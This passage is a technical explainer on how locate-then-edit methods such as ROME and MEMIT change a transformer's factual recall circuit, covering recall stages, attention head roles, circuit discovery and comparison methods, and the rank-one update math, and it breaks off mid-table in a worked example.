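# How locate-then-edit changes to a fact alter a language model's recall circuit

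## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what an edit changes

Knowledge editing means changing single facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. For instance, a developer may want to correct a model's outdated answer about who runs a company without retraining the model. Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). To test whether a model has learned the fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation, as in "The official language of France is", and check which word it predicts next. An edit aims to make the model predict a new object, o*, instead of o.

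Many editing methods change the weights of one layer or a few neighbouring layers, but the model computes its answer using all its layers and several words of the prompt. Tracing how an edit affects that computation requires some idea of how the model recalls an unedited fact.

### Residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

The models in question are autoregressive transformers: they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the vector at each position, the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position i after layer ℓ as

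$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The highest score marks the likeliest next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, and anything a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. A vector that an edit introduces in layer 5 can therefore reach a head in layer 20 directly.

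MLPs work on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. So information at the word "France", including whatever an edit writes there, has to pass through at least one attention head before it can affect the prediction at "is".

What a head moves is a weighted sum. In the notation of Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, slightly shortened here, head h adds to position t the vector

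$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h} \sum_j A_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

V(j) is the value vector the head computes from the residual stream at source position j. A(t,j) is the attention weight that position t gives to position j, and the weights over all source positions add up to one. The matrix W_O maps the weighted sum of value vectors back into the residual stream. The output is a sum over source positions, so one can split it into the part from the subject and the part from the relation words.

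A head thus has two parts. Its attention pattern, the set of weights A, determines where it reads, and its value path, the route through V and W_O, determines what it takes from there and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable because different weight matrices govern them.

An edit to an MLP touches none of these matrices. It changes the vector from which both parts of the head read, so either part may behave differently afterwards. If primes mark the quantities after the edit, the change in what a head draws from the subject position is, leaving out W_O,

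$$A'V' - AV = A\,(V' - V) + (A' - A)\,V'$$

The first term is a change in the value path, where the head attends to the subject as much as before but carries different information from it. The second is a change in the attention pattern. Because the attention weights sum to one, extra attention to the subject also reduces attention to other positions, including the relation words. Measuring the head's total contribution to the answer combines the two terms, and measuring only the attention weights misses the first.

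### The three stages of recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of this computation that matter most for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each prompt three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject's embeddings, and once with the noise but with one internal vector restored to its normal value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. The late layers at the prompt's final token were also important, and attention mattered more there.

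Geva and colleagues then studied what happens between the two sites in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built to test edits, and kept only prompts the model answered correctly. Their account has three stages, and most later work on edited facts starts from it.

In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, a step called **enrichment**. Geva and colleagues observed this with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens score highest. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the high-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured the effect by counting how many of the top 50 tokens at each layer occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after discarding common words. The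 share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut it by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

In **relation propagation**, information from the relation words reaches the final token. Researchers tested this by stopping the final token from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measuring the answer's probability. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject positions lowered it by up to 60% and had its largest effect at later layers, so the relation information arrives before the subject information.

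**Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token take the requested attribute from the enriched subject vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's update to the final token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the final token could not attend to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. In the subject vector itself, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so the heads do not simply copy the subject's strongest association.

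In 30.2% of the third stage's extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose value and output matrices map the subject's tokens to the attribute. Some of the knowledge therefore appears to be stored in attention weights, which an edit confined to MLPs would not change.

The methods have known weaknesses. The logit lens only approximates what a vector encodes, and it is least accurate in early layers. Blocking attention in one window of layers does not undo information transfers in earlier layers. A more serious problem is that the results may not generalise, because both models are GPT designs that were already old when the study appeared.

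Work on newer models supports the same overall account of recall but complicates its first stage. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early MLPs, as earlier work had found. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model that shares the Qwen design, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the subject's last token. The tests did not fully agree. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but severing them with Meng and colleagues' method had little. The finding rests partly on a third test, which sets the layers' outputs to zero.

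In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer. On 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the subject vector was ready early, after layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen. This usually required several layers, often with gaps between them. For 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a second sufficient set of layers, generally deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the models normally use these alternative sets. If they do, an edit to one layer may compete with other layers that still compute the old answer.

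### Mover, relation and mixed heads

Geva and colleagues largely treat the attention in each layer as a block. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) sorted individual heads by what they contribute at the final token, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. They used direct logit attribution, which passes a single head's output through the output matrix to measure how much it adds to the logit of the correct answer. They then measured how much of each head's contribution came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

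*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) applies the same test with names that have since become common. For a given relation, one adds up the contributions over many prompts q and takes the ratio

$$\rho = \left|\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{DLA}_s(q_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{DLA}_r(q_i)}\right|$$

where DLA_s is the contribution from subject tokens and DLA_r the contribution from relation tokens. A head with a ratio above 10 is a mover head (Chughtai and colleagues call it a subject head). A head with a ratio below 1/10 is a relation head. Everything in between counts as a mixed head.

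Mover heads attend from the final token to the subject and extract its attributes. Some do this regardless of the question. Chughtai and colleagues found one that raised the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads attend to the relation words and raise the scores of a whole class of candidate answers. On prompts about capitals, they raise the scores of many cities, and mostly the same ones whichever country the prompt names. Mixed heads do some of both. How these contributions combine into one answer is covered later, in the discussion of whether the relation still selects the object after an edit.

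Popovič and Färber offer some support for this division in newer models. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell five relations apart from the outputs of individual heads at the position just before the object. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the classifiers were right 91% of the time, but only 65% of the time when given just the part of each output that came from the subject's last token. Much of the relation signal must therefore come from other positions, although the classifiers can't show whether the model uses it.

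The labels depend on each head's contributions to the logits, which correlate imperfectly with its attention weights, and they apply to one relation at a time. An edit can also change a head's category without changing its parameters. If the edit makes the subject's vector strongly favour the new object, a head that used to draw equally on subject and relation will start to look like a mover head.

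### The official language of France

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced one fact through specific components of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. They removed connections from the model one at a time and kept those whose removal hurt the prediction. They call the small network that remains a knowledge circuit. In the labels below, L14H13 means head 13 of layer 14, and MLP17 means the MLP of layer 17, counting from zero.

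For the prompt "The official language of France is", the first notable component is L7H14, a relation head whose output favours language names such as "Arabic". It feeds strongly into L14H7, a mover head that attends to "France". Yao and colleagues suspect that L7H14 activates the mover head, but they did not test this.

Most of the visible processing then happens in two heads in layer 14. L14H13, a relation head, attends to the relation words and writes tokens such as "language". L14H7 moves information from "France" to the final token, and its output already contains "French". Both heads and a third, L15H0, feed into MLP17. L14H7 also connects directly to the model's output. "French" first becomes the top token at the final position after MLP17. Later heads, including the relation head L18H14 and the mover head L20H6, raise its probability further.

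To check that the heads had different roles, Yao and colleagues ablated heads, i.e. removed their output from the computation. Removing the mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the model had kept the category of answer but lost the information about the country. When they removed the relation head, words like "a" and "that" became more likely instead, so the information about the category had weakened.

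Earlier studies of heads similar to L14H7 proposed instead that such heads carry the subject's name to the final token, where an MLP converts "France" into "French". Yao and colleagues prefer extraction because the token "France" has almost no probability at the final position in any of these layers. That evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from the logit lens, and a vector could identify France in a form that the output matrix does not translate into the word.

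Which reading is correct matters for editing. If the mover head extracts the answer, an edit that places o* in the subject's vector puts it where the head already reads. If the head delivers the country and MLP17 converts it to the language, the edited MLP comes before the step that produces the answer, and o* has to overcome a conversion that still yields "French".

This 2024 result covers one prompt in a model far smaller than those now in use, but parts of the circuit recur for other facts. The head L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, and L21H12 appears for several relations that involve countries. Heads like these evidently serve many facts, so an edited fact could plausibly pass through them too. Their layer and head numbers apply only to GPT-2 medium.

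### What a locate-then-edit method changes

Locate-then-edit methods choose the weights they take to hold a fact and overwrite part of what is there. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with their tracing experiments, changes one MLP layer. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can install many facts at once. Both treat the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a stored vector when it receives a matching input. ROME first records the input that the subject produces at its last token. It then searches for an output vector which, placed at that point, makes the model predict o*. Finally it adjusts the matrix so that the recorded input yields the new vector, with as little disturbance to other inputs as possible. (The formulas come later, with the discussion of what the edit writes.)

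The edit doesn't change the weights of the attention heads or of the MLPs outside the edited layers. The search in the middle step runs through all of these components and accepts any vector that makes the model predict o* at the end of the prompt. The new object therefore doesn't have to reach the output by the same route as "French".

An edited fact may use the model's existing recall circuit or bypass it. If it uses the circuit, the same mover heads should attend to the subject about as much as before but carry the new object o* instead of the original object o, and the relation words should still determine which attribute the model outputs. Editing the subject's language would then leave the answer to a question about its capital unchanged. If the edited fact bypasses the circuit, the subject's vector may push o* towards the output so strongly that the relation has little effect, and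 the model may answer o* to questions about facts that were not edited. An edited fact could also do some of each, with the balance varying between heads.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after successful edits, and found that attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the added support for the new object. This indicates that attention is part of the path through which both models recall the edited fact. But the measurement covers whole attention layers, so it cannot identify the heads responsible or distinguish changes in their attention patterns from changes in the information they carry.

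## How circuits are found and compared before and after an edit

To see whether an edited fact uses the model's existing circuit, researchers have to trace the circuit in both the original and the edited model. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge connects a node to each later node that takes its output as input. Each node's input is the sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so researchers can change one term without changing the others. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so researchers need an algorithm to find the ones that make up the circuit.

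### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a measure of the model's performance on them, and a threshold τ.
2. Take a node, beginning with the output, and replace what one of its incoming edges carries with a substitute value.
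3. Run the model. If performance changes by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for every earlier node.

The edges that remain form the circuit. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had found.

Yao and colleagues used the ACDC software to find their knowledge circuits. For a fact (s, r, o) and a model G, they scored each edge e by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the correct object:

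$$S(e) = \log p_{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r)$$

The thresholds tested were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Since the score is a difference of logarithms, an edge stays in the circuit if removing it cuts the answer's probability by at least about 2%, 1% or 0.5%, respectively.

An edge whose removal makes the answer more likely has a negative score, so this rule discards it as well. The circuit therefore leaves out components that work against an object. This is a drawback when studying edits, because some components may still favour the old object, and a circuit traced for o* would not include them. Hanna and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores.

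The measured effect of ablating an edge also depends on what replaces its contribution. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, which replaces the contribution with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the source component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt, usually called the corrupted prompt. Zeros can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use, so performance may fall for reasons unrelated to the fact.

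Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal range than zero ablation does, but they remove less. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete only information that varies across the prompts. Suppose the original prompt asks for the official language of France and the corrupted prompt asks for that of Japan. A relation head that writes "language" gives much the same output on both, so swapping one output for the other changes little and the head looks unimportant. Zero ablation can make the same head look essential. Testing whether the relation still matters after an edit therefore requires zero ablation or a corrupted prompt with a different relation.

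Conmy and colleagues found that all the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Yao and colleagues needed one to two days of computation for each relation in GPT-2 medium. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every edge. For an edge from node u to node v, it multiplies the difference that corruption makes to u's output by the gradient of the loss L at v's input:

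$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L(x)$$

Here x is the normal prompt, z_u is u's output on it, and z'_u is u's output on the corrupted prompt. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two prompts. If the gradient is close to zero at the normal prompt, the edge gets a low score even if corrupting it would change the answer. This saturation problem can easily arise with log-probabilities, because the gradient of log p(o) with respect to o's logit is 1 − p(o), which is only 0.01 when p(o) is 0.99. A strong edit that brings p(o*) close to 1 would create this condition.

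Hanna and colleagues proposed a correction, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over m inputs that lie between the corrupted prompt x′ and the normal one, blended at the level of the token embeddings:

$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

If the answer changes somewhere along the way, some of these gradients will be large. Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient.

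They compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One was a recall task with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", where the corrupted prompt names another capital. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit is corrupted. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the fully corrupted one. On the capitals task, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP circuits at every circuit size. But on a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, both methods leveled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits based on real interventions passed 0.8.

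Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, apply EAP-IG to chained factual questions. In one prompt, the model has to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the corrupted version replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. They keep the K edges with the largest absolute scores, for example K = 4,000 in GPT-2 Large.

The top-scoring edges may not connect to one another, which is a weakness of selecting edges this way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this method on a copying task in Pythia models. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Hanna and colleagues got better circuits by selecting edges with a greedy search than by taking the top scorers, so the selection step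 may account for much of the EAP-IG circuits' low accuracy.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that every EAP variant, including EAP-IG, needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the normal one. EAP-IG also still estimates an intervention's effect without performing the intervention, so a finding based on EAP-IG alone needs to be checked by ablation.

### Reading components without changing them

The logit lens does not change the model's computation. Yao and colleagues apply it to individual components after normalising each one's output. The lens works poorly in early layers, so a component there may carry information even if its output is unreadable.

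Contribution scores put a number on the same idea. The method Cao and colleagues use splits a token's log-probability into shares from the attention and MLP components of each layer. For layer ℓ, component type c and token y, they compare the shares before and after an edit:

$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{\ell,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{\ell,c}(y)$$

They calculate this for both the new object, o*, and the original object, o, which distinguishes support for o* from suppression of o. These two effects are easy to confuse when a study reports only which answer scores higher.

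Both tools are observational. A head can write o* strongly and still be dispensable, because other heads also write o* or a later layer cancels what the head wrote. Direct logit attribution has the same limit. Its labels "mover head" and "relation head" describe what a head writes, but the answer may not depend on that head.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which ACDC uses, swaps internal vectors between two runs of a model. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, store the vectors, and then repeat one run with a chosen component's vector taken from the other. Noising puts a corrupted vector into the normal run to test whether the component is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a normal vector into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The tracing experiments behind ROME used denoising.

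Noising and denoising can disagree when components back each other up. Suppose two heads both carry o* to the final token and either one is enough. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so noising marks both as unimportant. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings o* back, so denoising finds both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, where the answer needs both heads, noising finds them and denoising misses them. Chen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. In its usual form, ACDC would drop whichever head of an OR gate it visits first and keep the other, because the answer then depends on the remaining head.

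Researchers can also patch activations between the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, because an edit doesn't change the model's architecture. Swapping one head's output between the two models isolates what the edit changed at that head, without needing a corrupted prompt.

### How well knowledge circuits reproduce recall

A circuit is useful evidence only if it can do the task more or less alone. Yao and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 medium for 14 relations, covering linguistic, commonsense and factual knowledge and social biases. For each relation, they built a circuit using a validation set of facts, most of which the full model could already answer. They then ran the circuit alone on those facts and on a separate test set. Their measure, Hit@10, counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely tokens, which is much easier than ranking first.

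With less than 10% of the model's edges, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the validation facts, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On the test facts they averaged 0.47, against 0.44 for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout. The averages hide very large differences:

| Relation | Validation, circuit | Test, full model | Test, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
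| Person's native language | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Landmark's country | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's capital | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuit for the colour inside a fruit does not reproduce most of what the model does. The test cannot be used to evaluate the circuit for capitals, because the full model failed on every test fact.

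On five relations, the circuit did better than the full model on the test facts. The gap was nearly 60 points for countries' languages, the relation in the France example. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise which the circuit leaves out. A simpler explanation is that their scoring rule removes edges that count against the right answer. Either way, if a circuit recalls facts that the full model cannot, it does not faithfully represent that model.

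Scores like these also depend on how one runs the circuit. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They showed that seemingly minor changes in the procedure can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the edges the algorithm selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

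### Measuring the overlap

Once there are two circuits, A from the original model and B from the edited one, the usual comparison is the Jaccard coefficient, also called intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This overlap score is 1 for identical sets of nodes or edges and 0 for sets with nothing in common. When Yao and colleagues compare circuits for direct and chained questions, they instead divide the number of shared nodes by the number of nodes in one circuit, |A ∩ B| / |A|. This measures how much of A reappears in B, so nodes found only in B don't affect it.

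An invented example shows how the measures differ. Before the edit, the circuit consists of an MLP in layer 5, a relation head R, a mover head V and a late MLP in layer 17. It has six edges: MLP5→V, R→V, R→MLP17, V→MLP17, V→output and MLP17→output. After an edit to MLP5, the relation head has gone and a new head N has appeared. The circuit now has five edges: MLP5→V, MLP5→N, V→MLP17, N→output and MLP17→output. Leaving out the input and output nodes, the comparison gives:

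| | Shared | In either circuit | Jaccard | Share of old circuit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Edges | 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

After the edit, the one head that read the relation is no longer in the circuit, and the new object has a new route to the output through N. Someone who saw only the node figures might miss these changes and conclude that the edit mostly reuses the circuit. They also couldn't tell from those figures whether V now carries o* or still carries o.

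Overlap also has to be judged against a baseline, because in Hanna and colleagues' experiments even circuits for unrelated tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, though their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Intermediate values were hard to interpret. For example, the circuit for the capitals task and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend running each circuit on the other's task. The equivalent test for an edit is to run the old circuit inside the edited model and check whether it produces o*.

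Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different edges, even when repeated extractions used equally common words. But the edges found only with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in models above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the extraction algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits. Copying is not factual recall, but editing studies should still trace the unedited model's circuit several times and treat a difference after the edit as meaningful only if it exceeds the differences between those repeats.

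Chen and colleagues' Circuit Distance sums, over all edges, the absolute change in each edge's causal effect between two versions of a model, rather than comparing lists of which edges belong to the circuit. Their Circuit Stability is the rank correlation between edge effects computed from two random samples of the same data. When Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B were fine-tuned, attention edges changed more than MLP edges, and some change occurred even on examples the model already answered perfectly. Fine-tuning alters far more weights than ROME does, so the size of these changes won't carry over to ROME edits. But because a circuit can shift even when there is no new fact to learn, an edit that writes the original object o again is a useful control.

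### What an edit does to the comparison

Every circuit depends on a threshold, a corrupted prompt and a target token, and an edit interferes with all three.

If the model gave "French" a probability of 60% before the edit and gives "German" 99% afterwards, removing one edge will tend to lower the answer's log-probability less than before, so the same threshold τ keeps fewer edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving to the next threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A difference in size alone limits the Jaccard coefficient J. If one circuit has twice as many edges as the other, J cannot exceed 0.5, even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

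Corrupting the edited model's prompt by replacing "France" with "Japan" removes both the subject and the trigger for the edit. The comparison then mixes how the model processes any country with how it processes an edited one. The components found also depend on which answers are compared. Scoring "German" against "Japanese" picks out components that identify the subject, whereas scoring "German" against "French" picks out those that affect whether the model gives the new answer or the old one.

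**Target token.** The original circuit produces "French" and the edited circuit produces "German", so some heads may differ only because they handle different words. Zhao and colleagues found partly different heads when they measured effects on the intermediate and final answers of a single chained prompt. Tracing "German" in both models doesn't solve this, because the original model gives it little probability after "The official language of France is". A better reference might be the unedited model's circuit for a prompt it already completes with "German", such as "The official language of Austria is". If the edited France circuit resembles the Austria circuit, the model is recalling the new fact much as it recalls ordinary ones.

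### Two hypotheses and their predictions

With these tools, an experiment can test whether the heads that carried o now carry o* (reuse) or other components do (bypass). In the France example, with "German" as the new object, the two predict:

| Test | Reuse | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the old mover heads | "German" loses about as much support as "French" did before | "German" survives |
| Run the old circuit alone in the edited model | It produces "German" | It fails, or still produces "French" |
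| Ask in other words | "German" | "German" if the subject alone triggers the edit; otherwise unreliable |
| Ask for the capital of France | "Paris" | "German" may intrude |
| Ask for a greeting in the official language of France | "Hallo" | "German" itself, or still "Bonjour" |

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that backup heads contribute more when researchers remove important ones, so "German" could survive the ablation test even if the edited model normally uses the old heads. Removing the old heads together, and repeating the test with "French" in the unedited model, gives a fairer comparison. The second test requires adding the connections from the edited MLP to the old heads if the old circuit lacks them, since otherwise the new object can't enter the circuit.

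Paraphrases are a poor test of whether an edit bypasses the recall circuit. ROME writes its change at the subject's last token, and "France" appears in almost any rewording, so a bypass that depends only on the subject would still pass. Questions about the subject's other relations are a better test, because an edit that takes effect regardless of the relation words should fail them even if it works well on paraphrases.

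Chained questions can distinguish the two hypotheses only when the edited fact comes first, as in the greeting example. If the edited fact is France's official language and the question asks for the official language of the country where Victor Hugo was born, the word "France" never appears, so the edited MLP may not receive the input that triggers the change. The edit could then fail under either hypothesis.

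## What the edit writes into the MLP

To change France's official language to German, ROME uses two vectors: a key that represents France inside one MLP, and a value that makes the rest of the model answer "German". MEMIT and AlphaEdit also use keys and values, but differ in how they spread or restrict the change.

### A weight matrix as a memory

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinearity σ turn the residual stream at a token into a long vector k, and the second matrix, W, turns k into the MLP's output m:

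$$k = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h + a)\big), \qquad m = Wk$$

Here h is the stream entering the layer, a is the attention output and γ is a normalisation step. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory that stores the value m under the key k.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the matrix W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ returns exactly vⱼ for the key kⱼ, because the products of kⱼ with all the other keys are zero. Real keys overlap, so W can only approximate the stored values. With the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of V, the W with the smallest squared error satisfies

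$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The matrix C = KKᵀ is, up to scale, the uncentred covariance of the keys. It shows which directions ordinary keys occupy and which of their coordinates tend to be large together. Nobody knows which key-value pairs a model stored in pretraining, but ROME needs only C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys taken from all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles.

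### Finding the key and the value

ROME computes the key k\* by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject and averaging k at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues used 20 such texts, of five or ten tokens each. Without the random text, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

These texts don't mention the relation, so k\* represents France and not France's language. In a sentence like "France's official language is", the vector at "France" cannot contain the relation, because the model only attends to earlier words. The edited MLP therefore gives much the same output when the question is about France's capital, and later layers have to select between the two facts.

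ROME finds the value v\* by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, keeps every weight in the model fixed, and minimises

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The prompt p is "The official language of France is", each xⱼ is a random text placed before it, and β is a constant weight. The first term falls as "German" becomes more likely. In the second term, p′ is the prompt "France is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions for p′ have moved from the original ones. The second term therefore penalises vectors that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing France is.

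The penalty doesn't always work. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. Neither term of the loss can be negative, so after an early stop the model typically gives o\* a probability of at least e^−0.05, or about 95%.

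### The rank-one update

ROME now looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k^* = v^*$$

Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. The old matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ, and subtracting this leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and using the constraint to solve for Λ yields

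$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

The derivation assumes that pretraining left W at the least-squares optimum, which is hard to check. But the same formula minimises the total change in outputs for ordinary keys, ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², whatever W was before.

The added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it has rank one. Its effect on an arbitrary key k is

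$$\hat W k = Wk + g(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The edit moves every key's output along the direction from France's old value to its new one, and g(k) sets how far. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes such edits as a gate that equals 1 for the edited subject and 0 for everything else. In ROME's formula, the gate is 1 for k\*, but it can take any value for other keys, including negative ones.

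### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have three coordinates, and the coordinates of a value are its support for "French", "German" and "Japanese". The unedited matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

France has the key (1, 0, 0), for which W returns (2, 0, 0), so the answer is "French". After the edit, W should return v\* = (0, 2, 0) for this key, a change of (−2, 2, 0). Japan's key, (0, 1, 0), is at right angles to France's, while Belgium's, (0.6, 0, 0.8), overlaps with it. A fourth key, (0, 0, 1), rarely occurs in ordinary text.

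If C is the identity matrix, g(k) is just the first coordinate of k. If the first and third coordinates tend to be large together, as they are in Belgium's key, C might instead be

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then C⁻¹k\* = (2/3, 0, −1/3), the denominator is 2/3, and g(k) equals the first coordinate minus half the third.

| Key | Before the edit | After, C = identity | After, correlated C |
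|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
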